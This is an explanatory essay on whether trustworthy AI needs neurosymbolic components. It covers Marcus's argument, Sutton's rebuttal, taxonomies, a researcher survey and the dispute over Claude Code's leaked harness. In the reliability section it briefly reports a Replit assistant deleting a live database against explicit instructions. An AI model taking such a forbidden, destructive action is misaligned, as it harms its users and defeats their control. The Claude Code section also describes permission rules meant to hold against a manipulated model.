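# The argument that trustworthy AI requires neurosymbolic components

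## Neural networks, symbols and what "trustworthy" means

The neurosymbolic thesis is the claim that artificial intelligence cannot be trustworthy without explicit symbolic components: rules, variables, stored facts, and programs that reason over them. Its best-known advocate is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. Since the 1990s he has argued for combining such components with neural networks, the technology behind nearly all of today's prominent AI. Researchers call the combination a neurosymbolic or hybrid system. Many specialists in neural networks reject the thesis. Some expect larger networks to become reliable by themselves, some think ordinary software around the network is enough, and others think a network can learn whatever the symbols were meant to supply.

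### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a very large arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Numbers go in (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say), pass through layers of simple units that multiply and add, and come out as other numbers, such as a score for "dog" and a score for "wolf". Each weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. Developers set the weights by training the network rather than choosing them by hand. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compared the weights to knobs in a review for the journal *Nature*. To adjust them, developers run the network on an example, measure how far its output is from the right answer, calculate whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and shift each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. They repeat this over many examples until the average error stops falling.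 Deep learning is the same procedure in networks with many layers.

A toy network with two weights shows the whole training cycle. Its output is wx + b, and its task is to add 2. The weights start at w = 1 and b = 0, and the first example is x = 3, for which the right answer is 5. The network outputs 3, which is 2 too low. If the error is half the square of the miss, its slope is −6 with respect to w and −2 with respect to b, so both weights should go up. Raising each by one tenth of the size of its slope gives w = 1.6 and b = 0.2, and the output is now exactly 5. But for x = 10 the network gives 16.2, when the right answer is 12. A second example (x = 1, answer 3) and more steps would bring the weights to w = 1 and b = 2, and the network would then be right for every number, but only because its designer gave it the form of a straight line. A network with billions of weights has no such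 simple form. Many settings of its weights fit the same examples but give different answers elsewhere, so developers test it on examples they held back from training. Those examples usually come from the same source as the training data, so a good score on them doesn't show how the network will handle out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from anything in training.

A large language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The network turns each token in its input into a vector (a long list of numbers), combines the vectors layer by layer, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a good model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.97 and spread the rest over thousands of alternatives. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities,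 adds it to the text and runs the network again, producing essays and computer programs one token at a time. Most leading models use a design called the transformer. Its "attention" mechanism helps the model focus on the parts of the input that matter most (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Developers train the models further after this initial training, and many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer.

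The draw is random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Whatever the model has learned about Paris being the capital of France is stored in its weights, mixed up with everything else it learned, rather than in a line that someone wrote.

### Variables, instances, bindings and operations

Ordinary computer programs work differently, by manipulating symbols. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) divides symbol manipulation into four elements and illustrates them with the equation y = x + 2. The letters x and y are variables, which can stand for any number. Particular numbers, such as 3 or 3.5, are instances. A binding temporarily ties a variable to an instance, so x might equal 3. Addition is an operation, which the programmer defines over the variable instead of listing individual cases, so it applies to any value of x.

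This is why the program needs no training examples to handle a new number. If x is 7,451, it returns 7,453, even if nobody has ever added anything to 7,451 before. A processor adds two numbers position by position, carrying where necessary, and uses the same procedure at every position whatever the digits are. Marcus gives the example of the circular shift, an instruction that moves each bit of a binary number along by one place and the last bit to the front. The chip has one small sub-operation per bit. He says such operations work "independently of experience", meaning that they work the first time anybody uses them.

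The guarantee has limits, and Marcus acknowledges the most obvious one, that programmers make mistakes. It also applies only to the kinds of input the programmer had in mind, so the addition fails if x is the word "giraffe". Most importantly, it covers only whether the program follows its rule, not whether the rule is right for the task. If the task actually required x + 3, the program will be wrong for every number.

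Variables can stand for people and objects as well as numbers. To represent "Ann gave Ben the book", a program can bind the roles of giver, recipient and gift to Ann, Ben and the book. A rule that the recipient ends up with the gift then works for any people and any object, including new names. If Ann and Ben swap roles, it follows that Ann ends up with the book. Marcus thinks much of common sense takes this general form. For example, people expect liquid to escape from a broken bottle whatever the bottle's size or colour, and whether it held water, coffee or a drink they have never tasted.

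Symbols have no built-in notion of likeness. According to LeCun and colleagues, the only thing that matters about a symbol in a logical system is whether it is the same as another symbol. Training a language model leaves the vectors for "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" close together, so much of what the model learns about one carries over to the other. A symbolic program would need somebody to state that both are days of the week. Symbols also don't explain where the rules come from. Marcus concedes that the apparatus of variables and operations "tells nothing about *learning*", and this is his main reason for wanting a hybrid rather than a return to purely symbolic programs.

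### Accuracy, reliability, explainability, trustworthiness

People who argue about trustworthy AI often conflate four properties, though a system can have some without the others. Accuracy, the average share of test cases a system gets right, is the easiest to measure, and most benchmarks report little else. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that this average hides much of what a user needs to know.

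Suppose two AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating software) each succeed 80% of the time. Agent A always succeeds on eight tasks out of ten and always fails on the other two, while Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task. A user can learn which two tasks to keep away from Agent A, but can't avoid Agent B's failures this way because they can happen on any task. Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of consistency by running each task many times, taking its success rate p, and averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks. Agent A scores 1 and Agent B scores 0.36. An agent that always failed every task would also score 1, so consistency alone is not a reason to use an agent.

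They therefore also measure how well accuracy holds up when a tool breaks or someone rephrases the request, and whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. They score the severity of failures separately, because including it in the overall average would hide a rare catastrophe. One of their cases is an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. When they applied the measures to 15 models in early 2026, they found that over two years of releases, accuracy had improved a lot and reliability only a little. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that when agents keep a memory or act on the outside world, evaluators should check whether the system can recover from a failure and whether people can govern it.

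For the neurosymbolic thesis, reliability is best defined as correct behaviour at a known, high rate across the conditions of use, including conditions unlike the training data. This is close to the engineers' definition, which *Trust & Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research* gives as the probability that an item can perform its function under given conditions for a stated time. The difficulty is in specifying the "given conditions". In an extract from their book *Rebooting AI*, which appears in The Economist's *Don’t trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis imagine a manufacturer who promises that an engine works 95% of the time but omits the temperatures at which it is safe to run. An engine maker can find those temperatures by testing, but nobody can list in advance all the situations that a driverless car or a chatbot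 will meet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded early in the year that existing techniques could reduce failure rates, but not to the level many high-stakes settings require.

Explainability is whether a person can find out why a system gave its answer. Symbolic programs seem to have an advantage here, since people can read their rules but can't find reasons by reading a list of a billion weights. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, makes this point in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, where he suggests that hybrids could suit military and medical decisions. But explainability and reliability are independent. A rule-based program with one false rule can produce a clear explanation of a wrong answer, and many people rightly depend on a pocket calculator without knowing how it multiplies. Marcus himself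 does not rank explanation very high. In an interview with The Economist, he called the search for explainable AI "a bandage", useful for debugging software that is not yet good enough, and said that the key was validation, meaning sound ways to establish that a system works in extraordinary as well as ordinary circumstances.

Trustworthiness is broader than any of these. Marcus says in a footnote to his 2020 paper that reliability does not guarantee it and is "just one prerequisite among many", along with values and good engineering practice. A completely reliable system could still do something its users would hate. The engineering measures listed in the extract in The Economist are safety margins, backup systems, fail-safes, designs that people can maintain, and laws that make all this compulsory. Marcus also told the magazine that a household robot would have to recognise the value of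 human life before it left the factory.

The thesis is that trustworthiness requires reliability, which in turn requires symbols. Even if both claims are true, a system that relies heavily on symbols may still deserve no trust.

### The dispute up to 2019

From the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s most AI researchers built symbolic systems, in which people wrote down facts and rules and a program drew the inferences. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections with about 450 rules and did as well as some experts. But rules were slow to collect and hard to maintain, and the programs failed on cases outside their speciality. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had championed neural networks in the 1950s, and researchers worked out how to train networks of several layers in the 1980s, but by the late 1990s most of the machine-learning community had given up on them. Opinion changed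 in 2012, when a deep network nearly halved the error rate of its best competitors at sorting about a million web images into 1,000 categories. At the end of their 2015 review, LeCun and colleagues predicted that major progress would come from systems that combine learning with complex reasoning, and called for operations on large vectors to replace the rule-based manipulation of symbols.

Marcus had made the opposite case well before that. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he argued that the networks of the day failed to acquire important parts of symbol manipulation, whereas infants seemed to have something like it. In a 1999 experiment of his, seven-month-olds who had heard patterns such as "la ta ta" recognised the same pattern in syllables that were new to them. *Rebooting AI* (Marcus and Davis, 2019) made the dispute one about trust. That September, in the *New York Times* article *How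 to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, Marcus and Davis (2019) argued that AI needed something completely different from better statistical pattern-finding, starting with a built-in grasp of time, space and causality. Marcus debated Yoshua Bengio in Montreal on 23 December, after a year of quarrelling on Twitter that *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* recounts. Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, reported that they found common ground on hybrid systems but disagreed over terminology and history. Two months after the debate, Marcus wrote that Bengio had talked about passing variables by name, a standard symbolic technique, but in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI* (2022) he wrote that Bengio had explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation. Both accounts could be fair if Bengio wanted networks to learn to do what variables do, without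 having that ability built in. This would fit the programme he had presented in the month of the debate, for a new generation of neural networks that could cope with unfamiliar data and causal structure.

A year after the debate, Marcus summed up its subject as whether big data and deep learning alone are enough for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as versatile as a person (Synced, *The Debate of the Next Decade*, 2020). In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would reach human-level intelligence. According to Scientific American, the vast majority said no, and most thought a heavy dose of symbolic AI would be necessary. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, told the magazine that adding a symbolic, hand-crafted element was probably a mistake.

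Those are questions about how capable AI can become, but a capable system isn't necessarily reliable. It can still make a serious mistake, such as deleting a database, while a simpler program may be dependable at a narrow task. The question about trust is whether AI must contain explicit symbolic components before anyone should rely on it where mistakes could do serious harm. The answer may well depend on whether the symbols have to be designed into the model, can be in the software around it, or can be present only in effect, because a network has learned to do the equivalent.

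## The argument, premise by premise

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus spreads his argument over some fifty pages of examples and replies to critics, and never sets it out as a list. It comes to roughly this:

1. People should not trust an AI system in open-ended conditions unless it behaves reliably there.
2. To behave reliably there, it needs abstract knowledge and an internal model of the world that it can update.
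3. Operations over variables are the only known machinery that handles such knowledge reliably.
4. Training a neural network on more data will not produce that machinery inside it.
5. Therefore trustworthy AI must combine symbol manipulation with learning.

### Reliability and models of the world

Marcus wants AI to apply what it knows as dependably as an ordinary adult does in open-ended conditions, where nobody can list the situations in advance. Premise 1 is hard to dispute for a system with that job, but it has little bearing on narrower programs. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, concede that calculator and calendar apps lack nearly everything on their list of requirements for trustworthy AI, and that people still know when to trust them.

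For premise 2, Marcus relies largely on the mistakes of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. When a prompt said that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, GPT-2 placed the clothes at "my mom's house". When another said that six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, it answered seventeen. Both answers were of the right kind (a place and a number) but wrong. Marcus concludes that GPT-2 had no record of individual things and how they change. A person who hears about two books on a shelf, and then about a third, updates a mental picture of the shelf. Marcus calls such a picture a cognitive model, which is one kind of world model.

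A DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games is an awkward case for this premise, because it reached superhuman scores at some of them with no explicit record of where the ball or the paddle was. Marcus responds with an experiment by Kansky and colleagues, who found that moving the paddle up by a few pixels in the game Breakout made performance collapse. This is decent evidence that a dependable player needs something like a model of the game, but not that the model must consist of symbols, since a network might track the ball in its own internal numbers. Marcus doubts this, again because such systems coped so badly with new circumstances.

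### From "only known" to "necessary"

Symbol manipulation clearly works, since virtually all the world's software depends on it. Marcus infers that robust AI must have it too, because it is "the only machinery that we know of" that can handle abstract knowledge reliably. This inference rests on the absence of known alternatives, so it can fail. In 1850, balloons were the only known machines that could carry a person through the air for any distance, but airplanes later did it too.

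The lack of a known alternative to symbols is stronger evidence that AI needs them if people have searched hard for one. Marcus says that some of the richest companies in the world had thoroughly tested relatively blank-slate networks by 2020 and still could not make them reason reliably about time, space or causality. But when he argues for more work on hybrids, he says that researchers have explored only a tiny part of the space of possible AI models. If so, the unexplored part could hold an alternative to symbols as easily as a good hybrid. His wording is often more cautious than the thesis. He calls it a conjecture that hybrids are a prerequisite for robust AI, and a "strong bet" that any robust system will bind variables and operate on them. He also quotes Bengio's opposite bet, that variants of deep learning can achieve something like symbolic computation by very different means.

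The word "reliably" is also a problem. Lenat and Marcus show how a program could work out whether a woman who sees her daughter take her first step is smiling. It needs six rules: a daughter is one of your children, people love their children, a first step is a significant accomplishment, people who see an event know who did what, the accomplishments of someone you love make you happy, and happy people smile. The program supposes that she is not smiling, combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction, and concludes that she is. Every inference is valid, but apart from the rule about daughters, the rules are only usually true. If each of the other five held 95% of the time, independently of the rest, all five would hold only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). For twenty such rules, the figure would be 36%.

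Lenat and Marcus acknowledge the problem and call the result a strong argument rather than a proof. Valid inference from such rules falls far short of guaranteeing correct conclusions at a known, high rate, but it leaves a record of the rules the system used, so someone can find the one that failed.

### Whether more data would be enough

The argument depends most on premise 4. Even if the first three premises are true, a network might learn to bind variables from its training data, and then nobody would have to build that ability in.

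Marcus supports it with two kinds of evidence. The first is experiments in which simple networks failed to extend a rule, such as "copy the input", beyond the range of their training examples. The second is the record of larger models up to early 2020. Meena, a chatbot Google had just announced, was trained on almost ten times as much text as GPT-2, yet in one conversation it named Avenged Sevenfold as both its favourite and its least favourite band. Marcus concluded that expecting cognitive models and reasoning to emerge from ever larger training sets was "like waiting for a miracle".

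Two language models released within about a year of each other are weak evidence for a claim about all future ones. They showed that the amounts of data used so far had not been enough, but only later systems could show whether any amount would be. Marcus himself wrote that more data alone was "probably" not the solution.

Marcus also allows for the possibility that a network succeeds and researchers who take it apart find that its components correspond exactly to variables, bindings and operations. He says this would be a victory for symbol manipulation as well as for neural networks, whatever the designers had intended. It would support the idea that reliable systems must do what symbols do, but it would also make premise 4 false and remove the reason for designing the symbols in.

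### The four steps

Marcus's research programme has four parts, each building on the ones before. The first is a hybrid architecture, and the second is large-scale knowledge, much of it abstract and causal. He expects a system to learn most of this knowledge, as people learn what a cigarette lighter does, but he wants it to start with built-in frameworks for time, space and causality, which would narrow down what it has to learn. He, Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue had already written some general axioms about containers, for example that a closed container completely surrounds an inner cavity. A robot with such axioms might work out how to pour from a kettle with an unfamiliar shape.

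The third part is reasoning. A system should learn that all humans are mortal and apply this to each person, rather than memorise that Plato was mortal, that Aristotle was mortal, and so on. The last part is a way for the system to build its own cognitive models from text or video. Marcus's best example of reasoning shows why this is needed. Cyc, a hand-built store of common sense, could draw subtle conclusions about what the characters in *Romeo and Juliet* know and intend, but only after engineers had translated the plot into formal logic.

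He says hybrids are necessary but not sufficient for robust intelligence, and compares his claim to the advice that a web browser should be written in a general-purpose programming language. The advice is sound, but most programs written in such a language are not browsers. He accepts that all four parts together might still not be enough. Five years later, evidence on whether actual hybrids deserve trust was still incomplete. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) found a "plethora of claims" about the trustworthiness of neurosymbolic systems but no full empirical study of it, and cited earlier work in which such systems routinely took shortcuts in their reasoning.

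### Other versions of the argument

In their 2023 paper, Marcus and Doug Lenat, the founder of Cyc, ask for much more than Marcus did in his 2020 paper. They list 16 capabilities that a general AI should have before anyone trusts it where errors have serious consequences. Some are kinds of inference, such as deduction and analogy. Others include explaining an answer down to the source of each fact, withdrawing a conclusion when new information arrives, recognizing the limits of its own knowledge, and following ethical principles that everyone it affects can inspect. Lenat and Marcus also want a more expressive logic than most symbolic systems use. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but Swedes all have the same king and not all the same mother. To express that difference, a formal language needs quantified variables, which a plain database of facts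 lacks.

The two papers differ most over where the knowledge comes from. In 2020 Marcus expected machines to learn most of it, and said the payoff from Cyc had not been compelling. In 2023 he and Lenat offered Cyc's tens of millions of hand-written assertions as a source of truth for language models. They also proposed joining two complete systems, with Cyc checking a language model's claims or generating true statements to train it, so the symbols could remain outside the network. The claim that every item on their list is necessary is open to challenge. Lenat and Marcus admit that their standard of explanation is higher than the one people usually apply to each other, so people already trust human experts who fall short of it. A follow-up, *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), agrees that language models are untrustworthy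 but points out that Cyc is itself proprietary and complex.

Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb, computer scientists who had worked on hybrids long before 2020, make the case historically. Their paper *Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave* (2020) presents the combination as the next phase of the field. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) argues that the knowledge-based systems of the 1980s had sound foundations but were inefficient, that the data-driven systems of the 2010s were efficient but unsound, and that a third wave should be both sound and efficient. It proposes to achieve trust through knowledge extraction, which describes in symbols what a network has learned. People can use these descriptions to interpret the network, ask what-if questions and, if necessary, intervene in its learning. This version of the argument is mainly about giving people a way to inspect and correct a network,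 whereas Marcus starts from what a mind needs to cope with the world.

Manas Gaur and Amit Sheth start from the language model instead. In *Building Trustworthy NeuroSymbolic AI Systems* (2023), they divide trustworthiness into consistency, reliability, explainability and safety, and use knowledge or rules to support each. For reliability, a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) guides several language models towards an answer they agree on. For safety, the system follows rules written by experts. Their proposal is closer to an engineering plan than to a theory of intelligence, and it could be useful even if Marcus is wrong about what networks can learn. Its weak point is that models with similar training data can agree on the same mistake.

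*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) is the latest and most modest restatement of the argument. It calls neurosymbolic approaches "the most promising path" to AI that combines pattern recognition with robust reasoning. Someone could accept that and still reject the thesis that trustworthy AI requires neurosymbolic components, since the most promising path need not be the only one.

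### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against Marcus's programme is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), published eleven months before Marcus's paper. Sutton argued from the history of AI that methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Researchers build in what they know and see quick gains, but progress then levels off, and a more general method overtakes them as computation gets cheaper. In 1997 a chess program beat Garry Kasparov through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract.

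Sutton advised researchers to stop building in simple ways of thinking about space, objects or other agents, and to build in only the methods that can discover them. This rules out the frameworks for time, space and causality that Marcus wants. It is less clearly an argument against symbols. Sutton recommends two general methods, search and learning, and Marcus counts DeepMind's AlphaGo as a hybrid because it uses neural networks to help search a symbolic tree of possible moves. So both men can claim Go as a success. They disagree mainly about how much knowledge people should build in.

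Marcus replied that Sutton's examples come from closed domains, namely games, object classification and speech recognition, while common sense is open-ended. In Go the rules never change, and a program can play itself millions of times and always find out who won. The Apollo 13 engineers had to solve an air-filter problem that nobody had practised, while the astronauts were running out of air. This is a fair limit on what Sutton's history proves, but it doesn't show that general methods fail in open domains, and those methods have since moved into such domains. By 2023 Lenat and Marcus were describing chatbots that could talk about almost anything for a few exchanges but also invented court cases and journal articles.

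In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton said that search and learning had "totally won" against methods based on human knowledge, including symbolic ones. But he also criticised language models. He said that they use enormous computation but are also a way of putting in human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He denied that they have a world model, because they predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He also said that nothing in gradient descent (the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights) makes a network generalise well, so when one does, it is because researchers adjusted it until it did. Patel disagreed, citing gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the progress of coding agents.

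Marcus could have made several of Sutton's complaints, but Sutton's remedy is an agent that learns its model of the world by acting and observing the results, with no symbols supplied by people. The argument for hybrids therefore has a gap, because proof that bigger language models will never be reliable would not establish premise 4, which has to cover every way of training a network, including untried ones. Sutton acknowledged a similar weakness in his own case, because the bitter lesson was an observation about seventy years of research and need not hold for the next seventy.

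### What AI researchers said in 2025

A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) gives some idea of how other researchers divide on these questions, but it supports the thesis less directly than press summaries suggested. Slightly over 55% of the 475 respondents chose to answer the questions on reasoning, one of which asked for "the minimal percentage of symbolic AI techniques required for reaching human-level reasoning". Of these, 61.8% put it at 50% or more, including 24.8% who put it at 75% or more, and the other 38.2% put it at 25% or less. The majority is therefore about 160 people, or a third of the whole sample. It is also unclear whether they meant half the code, half the computation or something else. Only 23.7% thought that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning.

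As Landymore reported in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, 76% of the survey's respondents thought that "scaling up" current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve artificial general intelligence. This is the survey's most quoted figure. The question covered all current approaches, not just neural networks.

For trustworthiness, 77% of respondents rated research on new neural network architectures important or very important, 70% said the same of models that can describe their own reasoning, and 61% of using understandable models instead of neural networks. For factual accuracy, 73% favoured new neural architectures and 70% external fact-checking tools. Most respondents (59%) agreed that trustworthiness, as the field currently formulates it, is ill-defined.

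## What counts as neurosymbolic, and what would refute the claim

Whether trustworthy AI needs neurosymbolic components depends partly on how "neurosymbolic" is defined. Definitions range from ones that cover nearly every AI product in use to ones that cover hardly any.

### Definitions

The computer scientist Henry Kautz gave the field its best-known taxonomy in a 2020 lecture. He sorted systems into six types by how their neural and symbolic parts connect:

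1. A network takes symbols in and puts symbols out. Machine translation is an example.
2. A symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine. AlphaGo's tree search asks its networks which moves look promising and who is winning.
3. A network turns raw input into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons over them. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner answers questions about pictures this way.
4. Developers put symbolic knowledge into the training data. One network learned to integrate functions from problems and solutions that algebra software had generated.
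5. Developers turn logical rules into part of the network's structure or training objective, as in Logic Tensor Networks.
6. A network calls a symbolic reasoner in the course of its own work. A chatbot that sends an equation to the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha is now a common example.

Type 1 includes every language model, since words are symbols. Garcez argues in *Neurosymbolic AI* (December 2025) that a language model is not neurosymbolic just because its input and output are symbols or because it was written in a programming language such as Python. He requires a symbolic system in the logician's sense, with variables and quantifiers, so that one rule covers infinitely many cases. One example is the rule that if A is greater than B and B is greater than C, then A is greater than C, which applies to both towers of blocks and handwritten digits.

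Garcez also distinguishes neurosymbolic integration from hybrid systems. Integration builds reasoning into the network, through its architecture or through a training penalty for outputs that break a rule. It also includes extracting rules from a trained network, reasoning with them and training the network further. A hybrid system keeps two separate components that communicate, such as a language model and a proof assistant that checks its output. The two designs allow different guarantees. A proof assistant checks each proof it receives, whatever produced it. Rules extracted from a network only approximate it, and researchers call the closeness of the match fidelity. If the rules agree with the network on 98% of inputs, even flawless reasoning from them guarantees nothing about the network's behavior on the other 2%.

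*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026), whose 17 authors include Garcez and Lamb, gives the broadest account. RAIL stands for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning, and any system can be placed on a scale for each. On the reasoning scale, for example, a language model's unaided step-by-step text is near the implicit end, formal logic is at the other end, and models that write and run Python are in between. The symbolic component can be "any computer program". The paper therefore covers language models with tools, DeepMind's Alpha systems, networks that obey the laws of physics, and the "glue code" that companies write around their models, which it calls implicitly neurosymbolic.

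That breadth is useful for comparing designs, but it makes "neurosymbolic" a poor test of anything. Chiatti and colleagues admit that their scales still lack operational criteria, formal definitions and metrics. Calling a system neurosymbolic also doesn't guarantee that it has the benefits of symbolic methods. In *Current Practices for Building LLM-Powered Reasoning Tools Are Ad Hoc*, Bembenek (2025) complains that people who combine language models with symbolic algorithms usually lose the algorithms' strong guarantees.

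### Three readings of the thesis

Taxonomies classify systems, but the thesis is about what a trustworthy system must have. People who argue about it have at least three different requirements in mind. On the built-in reading, developers must design symbolic machinery into the model itself. On the whole-system reading, the deployed system must include symbolic software, for example as a tool or a checker. The functional reading requires only that the system in effect binds variables and applies rules, even if it learned to do so by itself.

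The built-in reading has the strictest requirements and the functional reading the loosest, so a trustworthy system that did nothing like binding variables would refute all three. Evidence for the functional reading does not support the other two. The table sorts five hard cases by whether the system meets each reading's requirements.

| System | Built-in | Whole-system | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
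| AlphaGo | Yes, if the search is part of the model | Yes | Yes |
| Language model with a calculator | No | Yes | Yes, for arithmetic |
| Language model that writes and runs Python | No | Yes | Yes, for whatever the program computes |
| Language model reasoning in plain text | No | No | Only if it applies its rules dependably to new values |
| Network that has learned to bind variables | No | No | Yes |

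AlphaGo is hard to classify because "the model" could mean the trained networks or the whole program. Its designers wrote the tree search and the rules of Go by hand, and the program chooses every move by searching, so it seems fair to count the search as built into the model. Someone who uses "model" only for the networks would disagree.

The calculator, the symbolic part, is dependable but narrow. If a user asks how many pens are in 17 boxes of 23, the model has to decide to send 17 × 23, and the calculator then returns 391 every time. If the model sends 17 + 23 instead, the calculator returns 40 just as dependably. Chiatti and colleagues argue more generally that the reliability of such systems depends on which tool the model selects and how it combines the results, and that both steps are often brittle.

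A model that writes Python goes further, because it supplies the variables and operations itself and the designers supply only the interpreter. Garcez accepts that this kind of agent becomes neurosymbolic once something executes the code. He also attributes safety worries about agents to the unintended consequences of running code that has no formal semantics, so he does not think being neurosymbolic guarantees that an agent is safe.

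A model reasoning in plain text may write "let x = 3" as a program would, but the next line is another prediction, and nothing outside the network forces x to remain 3. Whether x stays 3 depends on what the network has learned.

### The dispute over Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, consists of a Claude language model and a harness, the ordinary software that runs the model's tools, manages its memory and limits its actions. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the harness's source code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a routine update included a file meant for internal debugging. According to *Inside Claude Code*, an intern at a blockchain company used the file to recover more than 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. Developers had made over 40,000 copies by the time Anthropic withdrew the package.

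Marcus responded in April with *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, a title that referred to Claude Code. He said the leak proved that Claude Code was not a pure language model. At its centre, he wrote, was a 3,167-line "kernel" called print.ts, largely one big IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, inside a deterministic loop that the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised. He said Anthropic had built it this way because it could not trust a language model to get patterns right. He then made a causal claim: "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." He called this a massive vindication of himself and of other researchers whom prominent figures had disparaged.

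He qualified the praise, saying that Claude Code was not "perfect, or even close", that its symbolic code was a mess, and that it had taken only the first of the four steps he set out in 2020.

His figures seem to come from *The Snake That Ate Itself*, a blog post that treats the same code as a scandal. The post gives 3,167 lines as the length of a single function in print.ts, and quotes a programmer who thought that function should be eight to ten separate modules. The function contains a loop that runs the agent, along with code for handling keyboard interruptions, usage limits, logging in to Amazon's cloud, loading plugins and switching between models. Nothing on that list looks like a store of knowledge or a reasoning engine.

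Critics objected that all software contains conditionals, so by this standard adding a password check would make a chatbot neurosymbolic. They also objected that the model does the reasoning. Course notes from the University of Virginia make the same point in advising students who build agents not to second-guess the model with elaborate decision trees, because the model provides the intelligence.

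*Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the critics their most detailed technical support. It analyses the program's architecture from its source code and appeared three days after Marcus's article, though not as a reply to him. It places the core of the program in a different file, query.ts, and describes that core as a simple loop. Suppose a user asks for a failing test to be fixed. The harness sends the conversation so far to the model, which returns a request, perhaps to run the test. The harness checks whether the command is allowed and, if so, runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The turn normally ends when a reply contains no request. The model decides which files to read, what is wrong and what to change.

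Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.6% of Claude Code's codebase is logic for AI decisions and the rest is operational infrastructure, which they describe as a deliberate choice. Other frameworks make developers write out the agent's possible steps as an explicit graph, whereas Claude Code leaves planning to the model, on the premise that better models benefit more from a rich set of tools than from constraints on their choices. This explanation is nearly the opposite of Marcus's, in which Anthropic resorted to classical AI because it could not rely on the model.

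But the same analysis contains a much better example for Marcus than print.ts. Before any command runs, the harness checks it against rules that allow it, forbid it or require the user's approval. A rule that forbids a command always overrides one that allows it, even if the second is more specific, and if no rule matches, the harness prompts the user by default. These rules are operations over variables, so they work the same way for every command that fits the pattern. A manipulated model cannot override them, because they run in separate code. Anthropic had found that users approve about 93% of permission requests, so it could not count on people to catch a bad one. Explicit rules help make this agent trustworthy, but they are not enough on their own. One of the safety layers is a neural classifier, and a rule that forbids a delete command will not necessarily match a script with the same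 effect.

In May, Marcus broadened his case in a post on X that the aggregator traeai reproduces, citing 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code. The tools are a good reason for the label, because a compiler or test suite manipulates symbols and its results change what the model does next. The line count isn't a good reason, because it includes the code that draws the screen.

Claude Code is neurosymbolic by the RAIL definition, by Kautz's sixth type and apparently by Garcez's standard too, but that doesn't show whether being neurosymbolic makes it better. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka thinks the system around the model often matters as much as the model, and that this helps explain why Claude Code can seem far more capable than the same model in a chat window. Some such system is necessary, because a model that cannot open a file or run a test can hardly fix a large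 program.

A more elaborate harness doesn't seem to add much, though. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the length of the tasks a model can complete 50% of the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a bare loop that acts, looks at the result and repeats. When METR resampled the data many times, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of samples, which is nearly a tie. OpenAI's harness, Codex, beat METR's own in only 14.5%. The tasks ran without human input, which may put products designed for interactive use at a disadvantage.

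In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of the coding tool Qwen Code on 50 bug-fixing tasks, using the same model throughout. The success rate did not improve significantly, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. With only 50 tasks, the success rate for each release has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so the study could have missed modest gains.

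Neither experiment tests Marcus's claim directly, because every version of every agent had tools and a loop. They do undermine the idea that a 3,167-line function is the main reason for Claude Code's success. Testing his statement that scaling was not the reason would require running older and smaller models in the same harness, and he offered no such experiment.

### Whether anything could refute the thesis

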